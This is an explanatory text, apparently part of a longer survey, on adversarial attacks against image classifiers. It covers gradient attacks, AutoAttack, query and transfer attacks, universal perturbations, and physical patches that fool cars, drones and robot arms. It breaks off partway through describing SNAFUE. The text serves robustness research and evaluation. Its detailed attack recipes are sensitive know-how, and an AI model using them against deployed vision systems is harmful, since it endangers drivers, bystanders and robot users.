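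The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) recounts that GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The size of the perturbation, ε, was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values.

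Goodfellow and colleagues used larger values of ε on whole test sets. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a big change, about 64 of the 255 steps, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the error rate was 87.15%.

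Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linear approximation works even for a network with many layers, because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When they moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's logit was also mostly linear along the straight path from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These results suggest that adversarial images fill broad regions, and count against the earlier guess that they are scattered like the rational numbers. Random noise misses these regions because it rarely points towards them.

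Training on random noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues added random changes of ±ε to the training digits, and FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the rate was 90.4%. Random noise hardly changes the network's scores, so training on it has little effect.

### Many small steps

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide to the loss further away. On Inception v3, a later ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could always produce some wrong label. When they chose the wrong label at random, a single step produced it for only 2% of images, however large they let ε grow. Repeated smaller steps produced it for 99%.

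The standard repeated version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced as a test for defences. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
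4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes to the nearest end.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, then restart from new random noise.

The attack succeeds if any restart produces a wrong label. Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)}))\right)$$

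where Π is the projection. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use 50 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts. With a budget of 8/255, each step is then 2/255. If a stored value of 120 has already risen to 128, a further step up to 130 goes back to 128, but a step down to 126 stands.

An invented example with two pixel values shows what the repetition and the restarts add. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and suppose that a wrong label's logit rises by

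$$2a+b-4\max(0,\;a+b-1)$$

The last term stands for a hidden unit that switches on when a + b exceeds 1 and counts against the wrong label.

| Attack | Changes (a, b) it reaches | Best rise in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 1 from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −1 |
| Steps of 0.25 from (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5), … | 1.5 |
| Steps of 0.25 from (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, −0.25), (1, 0), … | 2 |

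The single step overshoots and leaves the wrong label with a lower score than before. The small steps do better, then jump back and forth across the point where the hidden unit switches on. Starting from a different point leads to (1, 0), the best perturbation within the budget.

Repetition makes the attack much stronger on real networks. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.06. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.98% on clean images to 18.72% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. The accuracy of a large vision transformer, a newer type of network, fell from 98.12% to 22.67% under FGSM and 12.05% under PGD. On ImageNet, PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.10% to 9.67%.

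Restarts matter most for networks that already resist the attack. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Using 100 steps without restarts lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, its accuracy on a subset of 1,000 images was 52.9%. Restarts can also help against more ordinary networks. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised PGD's success on vision transformers and CLIP models across four datasets.

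### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the greatest damage within it. Carlini and Wagner reverse the problem: they fix the wrong label t and look for the smallest change that produces it. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\left(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;0\right)$$

where Z(x')<sub>i</sub> is the logit of label i. The function f measures how far the target trails the highest-scoring other label, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. The constant c sets how much the attack cares about the label compared with the size of the change.

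Suppose the attack can change only one value, and changing it by δ leaves the target label's score 3 − 2δ behind. Until that gap closes, the attack minimises δ² + c(3 − 2δ), which is smallest at δ = c. With c = 1, the attack fails because δ = 1 leaves a gap of 1. With c = 1.5, the gap closes at δ = 1.5, the smallest change that works. In a real network, setting c too high puts too much weight on reaching the target label and makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

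They compared seven versions of f and found that the choice could change the size of the perturbation by a factor of three. The usual training loss did worst. It depends on confidences, which barely change when the network is very sure of its answer, while logits change much more evenly. In their measurements, the gradient of the training loss was about 2<sup>−20</sup> near the original image but about 2<sup>−1</sup> near the closest adversarial image, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

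Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them can leave the search stuck, because the gradient of a clipped value is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a variable w for each pixel value and set the value to ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies in the allowed range. They also start from several random points near the original image, for the same reason that PGD uses random starts.

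Saving the image can also erase the attack, because pixel values are rounded. The ℓ2 attack needed an average distance of 0.96 to reach a random target on Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Spread evenly over all the input values, that is less than half of one of the 255 steps, so rounding could return every value to the original. Carlini and Wagner round the values and, where necessary, adjust them one at a time until the model gives the wrong label again. This always worked, and their success rates include this step.

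On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, all three versions of the attack produced the randomly chosen target label every time. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.006 for the ℓ∞ version, compared with 0.01 for the repeated sign method. The version that minimises the number of altered pixels changed an average of 48 out of 89,401 pixels to produce any wrong label, and 410 to produce a randomly chosen one. The ℓ2 attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier methods. Still, none of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker but inconvenient for someone testing many models.

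### AutoAttack

An attack can fail because it is badly tuned, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that no adversarial image exists. This became a serious problem as researchers published defences and tested them with their own PGD settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove the need for tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

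Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step and return to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. This lets them explore widely at the start and search more finely later.

One version uses the ordinary training loss. The other uses a loss built from differences between logits:

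$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here y is the correct label, and z<sub>(1)</sub> and z<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two largest logits are 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change this loss or the predicted label, but it makes the network's confidence so close to 100% that a computer rounds the gradient of the training loss to zero. Defences that hide a useful gradient like this are called gradient masking. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

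The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. Croce and Hein chose such different methods because each can fail badly on some networks, as these results on three CIFAR-10 defences show:

| Accuracy (%) | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
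| PGD version, training loss | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| PGD version, DLR loss | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |

Defence B would look excellent if it were tested only with the training loss. FAB has no effect on defence C, but Square Attack removes most of its protection. Defence A, from the paper that introduced PGD, gives similar results under all three gradient-based attacks, which makes its score more believable.

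Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 such models from published papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The original tests were too weak, and Croce and Hein showed this without adapting AutoAttack to any particular defence.

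That made AutoAttack a natural choice for a public ranking. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare more than 120 models, with the same ℓ∞ limit for every model on a dataset (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet). To save time, the four attacks run in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The ranking excludes networks that have zero gradients, answer partly at random, or run an optimisation for every image, because standard attacks can fail on these even when the networks aren't robust. It also accepts results from other attacks. For the top CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 paper's ranking, the best of these reduced accuracy to 66.56%, compared with 66.58% for AutoAttack.

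AutoAttack can still miss adversarial images, and Croce and Hein call it a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one. It is also slow. Evans and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as long as PGD. They used it on the ImageNet ResNet-50 in 2026 and measured an accuracy of 3.82%, compared with 9.67% under PGD. Their image-quality measurements show that the attacks distorted the photographs by different amounts, so the gap between these figures doesn't show how much AutoAttack improves on PGD.

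### Attacks that only ask for answers

Some services return the score for each label but keep the weights secret. An attacker could still estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. For a 224 by 224 color image, this takes about 150,000 queries per gradient, so ten steps of PGD would take about 1.5 million.

Square Attack avoids this by using random search. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, staying within the budget, and queries the model. If the correct label's lead shrinks, it keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it and tries another. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

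Against defence A in the table, Square Attack changed the answer for 39% of the images that the network had labelled correctly, and the four attacks together changed it for 49%. Against an ImageNet defence, with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 26% and 56%. These networks had been trained on attacked images, so ordinary networks are probably more vulnerable than these figures suggest. Having the weights usually helps an attacker, but on eight of nine MNIST defences Square Attack did better than each of the three gradient-based attacks, and on the ninth it tied with the best of them.

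A model that returns only its top label gives the attacker much less information. Almost every small change leaves the label as it was, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. A common solution is to start from an image with a different label, such as a photograph of something else, and move toward the original. Somewhere on the line between the two images, the label changes. Binary search finds this point to within a millionth of the line's length in 20 queries. The attacker then tries other directions and keeps whichever one makes the label change closer to the original.

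RayS is a strong attack of this kind, and its developers used it to rank defences. Croce and colleagues note that it tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the tests in the papers that introduced the defences. So a failed RayS attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. This limitation matters much less to an attacker who can make many queries and needs only one photograph to work.

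### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who can't query the model can still compute a perturbation on a substitute network. The substitute's gradient only has to be roughly right. In the linear example, suppose it has the correct sign for 55% of the inputs and the wrong sign for 45%. The net effect is a tenth of 5.9, or 0.59, which is still about 39 times the typical effect of random signs. The attacker can compensate for the smaller effect by using a larger perturbation.

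How often this works depends heavily on the method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. They altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, mostly using ResNet-50 as the substitute. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers. These are some of the success rates when any wrong label counted:

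| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With resized and padded copies | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Repeated FGSM almost always fools the substitute, but it transfers less well than a single step. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting because the extra steps exploit details that only the substitute has. Momentum reduces the problem by adding a fraction of the earlier gradients to the current one, so a direction has little influence unless it persists over several steps.

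Another remedy is to compute gradients on altered copies of the picture. An early version resized and padded the picture. OPS, the strongest method in the table, combines many image transformations with random perturbations. A perturbation that works under all these changes is less likely to depend on one network's peculiarities. Other methods average gradients from nearby images for a similar reason, and the best of these reached 68.4% on ViT.

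Using several substitute models also helps, though less than using a good attack method. With momentum alone, attacking four convolutional networks at once raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, and on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%.

The OPS results suggest that keeping a classifier's weights secret is a weak defence. But the attacks' budget for changing an image is four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, so some of the changes may be visible. The success rate also includes every altered image that a model mislabels, even any it would have mislabelled unaltered, so a rate as low as 7.5% may include few real successes. Wang and colleagues note that many papers compared new attacks only with weak older ones, and that several of the newer methods did worse than an established one in their tests. They also recommend saving each image in a normal format before testing it, since real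 attackers usually have to submit a file.

Making a model give a chosen wrong label is much harder than making it give any wrong label. On ViT, the success rate of OPS fell from 90.6% for any wrong label to 13.0% for a chosen one. Another attack produced the chosen label every time on ResNet-50 but only 0.9% of the time on ViT. The best targeted method on average was L2T, which learns which transformations to combine during the attack. It succeeded 41.5% of the time on ViT and 84.3% on Swin.

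When two models misclassify the same adversarial image, they often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. One explanation is that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. In an artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues saw the transfer of attacks between networks rise from 5% to 98% as these arrangements became more alike.

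Attacks on models that take both images and text use much the same approach. Wang and colleagues say these attacks transfer because the models represent pictures and words in a shared space, where a perturbation can break the match between a picture and its description. But they give no success rates for these models. The classifiers they tested had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a commercial multimodal model can describe a picture in free text. A success rate of 90% on ViT is therefore a poor basis for predicting how often such a model would misrecognise the same picture.

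### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single δ that an attacker can add to many photographs, including ones the attacker has never seen. To find one, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of N images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}J(x_k+\delta,\,y_k)$$

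With a small modification, PGD can compute a universal perturbation, a single δ meant to fool the model on many images. At each step, the attacker averages the gradients over a batch of images, moves δ by the signs of the average, and clips it to the budget. The attacker then tests δ on new photographs to see whether it works beyond the images used to compute it.

The best perturbation for a linear model is easy to compute because it is ε sign(w), which doesn't depend on the image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They added one fixed pattern to every example of one digit and subtracted it from every example of the other. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

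In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image because different hidden units switch on, so a shared perturbation can use only the part of the gradient that the images have in common. By the same calculation as for transfer, if the shared signs are right for 55% of the inputs on a typical photograph, the perturbation must be ten times as large as an image-specific one to have the same effect, or 10/255 instead of 1/255. That would still be fairly faint. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that perturbations carry over between images, because the direction matters more than the exact starting point, but their 99% figure comes from a linear model and doesn't measure how well this works in a deep one.

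A universal perturbation is practical because the attacker can do all the computing in advance. The attacker could then put it on a camera's lens or into a video stream without analysing the scene. The printed patch, though conspicuous, has the same advantage.

As a compromise between the two approaches, some attackers train a second network to produce the perturbations. This generator tailors each perturbation to its photograph, but after training it needs only one pass and no gradients. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best generator fooled Inception-v3 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 53.5%. It fooled both models far more often than repeated FGSM did, but OPS, which optimises every image separately, did far better on ViT.

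## Patches that fool a classifier in any scene

A faint universal perturbation has to cover the whole image, so the attacker needs access to the camera or the file. A printed patch only has to be in view, but it must fool the classifier while filling a small part of the picture, whatever else the picture shows.

### One sticker for every photograph

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a sticker that makes classifiers answer "toaster". They define an operation A(p, x, l, t) that rotates or resizes the patch p by a transformation t and pastes it over the image x at location l. Training looks for the patch with the highest value of

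$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right]$$

where ŷ is the target label and 𝔼 is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations. As with a universal perturbation, each step follows the average gradient over a batch of photographs, but here the attacker pastes the patch into each one at a random place, size and angle.

Averaging the logarithm of the confidence favours patches that work fairly well in every scene, because a near-total failure in one scene lowers the average more than near-certainty in the others raises it. Suppose patch A gives the target label 99% confidence in two scenes and 1% in a third, while patch B gives it 60% in all three. Patch A has the higher average confidence, 66% against 60%, but its average log confidence is lower, −1.54 against −0.51.

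Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet networks at once. When they photographed a banana on a table, one of these networks, VGG16, classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed copy of the patch beside the banana, VGG16 classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. To test whether a patch would fool a model it wasn't trained on, they also trained one on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations in 400 test photographs.

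As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the computed patches. The patch therefore does more than add a small toaster to the scene. They suspect that it exploits the use of one label per picture in training, which forces a network to pick out the most prominent item. An optimiser can make a patch more prominent to the network than any real object. If so, they predict that a detector, which labels each object separately, should detect a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana, but they did not test this.

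The sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright. It had some effect on a phone app that the team had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. A patch that the team disguised with a tie-dye pattern and cut into a peace sign still kept much of its power.

### Why averaging helps a patch survive a camera

Printing shifts the colours of an image, and photographing the print adds noise, blur, uneven light and a new viewing angle. A perturbation computed for exact pixel values often loses its effect along the way. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the remedy that Brown and colleagues adapted, which is to include such changes in the average. If t is one random combination of changes, x the original and x′ the altered version, the attack maximises

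$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\|\text{LAB}(t(x'))-\text{LAB}(t(x))\|_2\right]$$

The first term is the average log confidence in the target label y<sub>t</sub>. The second penalises visible differences from the original, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches the difference people perceive. A patch doesn't need this second term because it doesn't have to resemble what it covers.

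An invented example shows why the average helps. Suppose stripes one pixel wide add 5 to the target's logit when they line up exactly with the pattern the network responds to. If the patch moves sideways by one pixel, every bright stripe falls where a dark one should be, and the effect becomes −5. Over both positions the average is zero, so training has no reason to build up the stripes. A blob 20 pixels wide might add 3 in one position and 2.9 in the other, so it survives. Blur works in the same way, because it mixes neighbouring stripes into grey but barely changes the blob. (Feature visualization uses random shifts for much the same reason.)

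A pattern that fools the classifier under thousands of random simulated combinations of tilt, noise and colour error will probably also fool it under similar real ones, so the simulation doesn't have to reproduce a particular printer or camera.

Athalye and colleagues first tested in simulation whether altered images still fool a classifier after they are transformed. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make the classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then applied 1,000 random transformations to each. The classifier gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. They then optimised the surface colouring of ten 3D models for 20 target labels each, and the classifier gave the target label 83.4% of the time.

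Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", the intended wrong label, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso", again as intended, in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It had labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. They also found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

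### Road signs and commercial cars

An attacker who wants to change one particular object can use a sticker designed for it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers for a stop sign by minimising

$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\left(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\right)\right]$$

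The mask M confines the perturbation to a few regions that look like graffiti, and the first term keeps it small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours a printer can't produce. For each colour in the sticker, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so an exact match contributes zero. The last term is the loss for the target label y*, averaged over real and synthetically altered photographs of the sign. T<sub>i</sub> fits the sticker to the sign's angle in each image.

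In the stationary test, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, but its confidence was only 37% to 79%. In video from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, it gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. But Eykholt and colleagues built this classifier themselves to recognise just 17 types of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With roughly random crops, the average rate fell to 70%.

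*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the sign reader of a commercial car on the road. A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), had much less alarming results. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the software, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They made each patch using two public models and tried it on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024.

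Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign type, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. So these attacks can work on a commercial car, but success in a paper's own tests does not reliably predict success on another car. Wang and colleagues tested few conditions, driving only at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons.

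They suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the failures. Three of the cars remembered a sign after detecting it for only a second or so, even when the team then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it works at all of them only 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has only a 10% chance of being detected at each of the 20 moments, the car detects it at least once 88% of the time.

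Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the two successful attacks were on a car that had it. Perhaps most of the patches didn't transfer to the cars' unknown models. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) similarly cites a finding that an attack can make one component of a complete driving system miss over 70% of objects without affecting the driving, because tracking, planning and control come afterwards.

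### Drones and robots

Tests on whole machines avoid this gap because they show what the machine does. In *FlyTrap* (2025), researchers printed adversarial patterns on umbrellas to draw in drones that follow a person by camera. They designed the patterns on models they had access to, then used them against three commercial drones: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. In demonstrations, the attacks led to the drones being captured or crashing.

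*Beyond Crash* (2026) showed patches on a phone screen to a test vehicle programmed to drive straight ahead. As the screen switched between patches for left, straight and right, the steering followed them through the whole sequence in both test environments. The patches' training had included random changes in brightness, contrast, size and blur.

Much of the newest work targets robot arms run by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, trained a single patch that transferred between several such models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made a stronger one by placing it under the object that the robot has to pick up. They had no particular wrong movement in mind. They chose pixels that would make one model's last hidden activations differ as much as possible from its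 activations without the patch, then used the same patch on four other models. These are the average shares of simulated tasks that the robots completed:

| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch under the object | Optimised patch at the most harmful of three other spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used in training) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 76.0% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 80.3% |
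| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 76.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 75.3% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 50.0% |

The random patch is an important control because it shows that any unfamiliar coloured square under the object causes some failures. For FastWAM, the random patch under the object caused more failures than the optimised patch did elsewhere on the table. But the optimised patch still caused many more failures than the random one in the same position.

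The patch's position also determines which part of a task goes wrong. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robot succeeded in only 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% of the failures, it had handled the first object correctly. They report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but all these figures come from simulation.

### Optimising features instead of pixels

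Patches optimised pixel by pixel work, but they often look like coloured static, so they reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for patches that a person could describe. They changed the activations inside BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture through a stack of layers, instead of changing pixels directly. BigGAN had learned to make pictures of objects, so changing its activations tends to change shapes, colours and parts of objects.

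With δ as the change inside the generator and a = A(x, δ, t, l) as the finished image, they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(a),y_{\text{targ}}\big)+\lambda_1 TV(a)+\lambda_2L_{\text{logistic}}\big(D(P(a))\big)+\lambda_3H\big(C'(P(a))\big)-\lambda_4L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C'(P(a)),y_{\text{targ}}\big)\Big]$$

Here P(a) is the patch alone, enlarged to the size of a full picture, and each λ is the weight of one term.

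- The first term is −ln of the confidence that the attacked classifier C gives the target label. Minimising it is the same as maximising the objective for the toaster patch.
- TV, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it discourages fine static.
- The third term uses the discriminator D, a network trained alongside the generator to tell real pictures from generated ones. The term is small when D takes the patch for a real picture.
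- H is the entropy of the answer that a second classifier C′ gives for the patch alone. It is zero when C′ is certain of one label and 6.9 when it spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 labels, so the term favours patches that look like some definite thing.
- The last term has a minus sign. If C′ gives the target label 50% confidence, the term contributes −0.69 before weighting, and at 1% it contributes −4.6. The loss is therefore lower when the patch alone doesn't look like the target.

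The first and last terms conflict because the patch has to make the network classify the whole scene as, say, a pufferfish without looking like a pufferfish itself. For C′, the team used classifiers trained on attacked images because these gave patches that were easier to interpret.

They limited each patch to 1/16 of the image, or 56 by 56 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. During training, they varied the patch's colour, blur, noise, rotation and perspective. To see which parts of the method mattered, they tested seven versions on a ResNet-50, with 250 successfully disguised patches for each. The version that optimised pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had done, produced the lowest confidence in the target class.

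Natural pictures of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, produced a mean target confidence of only 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even guess over 1,000 labels. A small picture of the target barely affects the answer, which matches the result with the real toaster. The generated patches are therefore unlikely to work just by containing a little of the target.

For a physical test, the team made another 100 patches, printed the ten with the highest confidence, and photographed each beside nine household objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The mean target confidence over the 90 photographs was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. A spread this large indicates that the patches worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. Because these were the ten best patches, a typical one would probably do worse. Still, the mean was more than half its digital value,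 which is a good result for patches that nobody adjusted for a particular printer.

Some disguised patches still resemble their target class. One patch for "pufferfish" shows a crane, and the network classifies it as a crane when the patch fills the whole image. But Casper and colleagues noticed that the crane's colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish's. When the patch is shrunk to the size used in the attack, the crane's finer details may fade, leaving the features that look like a pufferfish.

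Newer generators can serve the same purpose. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in many steps. Between steps, they nudged its internal representation towards pictures that would make a robot arm carry out a chosen action. A printed patch made a real arm freeze while it was putting bread into a basket. The arm resumed when they took the patch away and froze again when they put it back.

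In simulation, the robot failed 86% of tasks when shown patches optimised with access only to its actions. It failed 23.5% without any patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in its place, so the optimisation accounts for only about half of the failures. The default search also used about 205,000 queries per patch, which a robot's owner might notice.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

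Casper and colleagues also used patches to find out what the network had learned about bees and flies. They trained the patches, without the three disguise terms, to make the network classify photographs of bees as "fly". The generator's patches showed coloured circles, while a pixel-level patch made for the same purpose showed only fine patterns.

This suggested that coloured circles on a photograph of a bee count as evidence for "fly". A traffic light has coloured circles, so the team pasted a picture of one onto the photograph. The network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

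The synthetic patch alone could not show which of its features fools the network, because its success fits several explanations equally well. The network could be responding to circles that resemble a fly's bulging eyes, to the patch's particular colours and edges, or to a faint pattern, invisible to people, that the optimiser may have produced.

The traffic light helps distinguish between some of them. Nobody optimised its pixels against the network, so it contains no computed pattern. If the circles were only decoration and a hidden pattern fooled the network, a traffic light should have had little effect. Like the guess about the baseball and the shark, the interpretation led to a prediction that could easily have been wrong.

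The team also checked whether a simpler method, feature visualization of the "fly" label alone, would have suggested adding a traffic light. They found little in the visualizations that looked like one. This makes sense if the circles matter mainly in combination with a bee, because patches trained on photographs of bees can find such combinations, while a visualization of "fly" alone may not. Similarly, patches had suggested that adding a blue object to an Indian elephant would produce "African elephant", but the visualizations for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

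The evidence is still fairly thin. The rise to 97% comes from one photograph, which the network was already unsure about. For each pair, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures and showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted object raised the target's confidence most. If an irrelevant object changed the label in 5% of photographs, the chance of it working on at least six of 50 would be about 4%, but the chance of at least one of ten such objects doing so would be about 32%. Results for all 50 photographs, with randomly chosen objects as a control, would be much more convincing.

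The traffic light differs from a plain bee photograph not only in its circles but also in its dark casing and straight edges, either of which might contribute. Painting out the lamps on the same traffic light would test the effect of the circles more directly. Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept, and it relied on a person to notice the circles and think of a traffic light.

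## Searching automatically for everyday objects that change the label

People chose the baseball, the igloo and the traffic light by hand after studying a network. That is far too slow to cover ImageNet, whose 1,000 labels make 999,000 pairs of a right label and a wrong one. Casper and colleagues automated the search in the 2022 paper that reproduced the baseball attack on a second network. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), uses synthetic patches to guide a search through a large collection of ordinary pictures. If a patch fools the network because of a visible pattern, a natural picture that produces similar activations may fool it too.

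### How SNAFUE works

The search starts with a source label, such as "photocopier", and a target label, such as "printer".

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with an image generator to make the network label any photocopier "printer", and keep the ten strongest.
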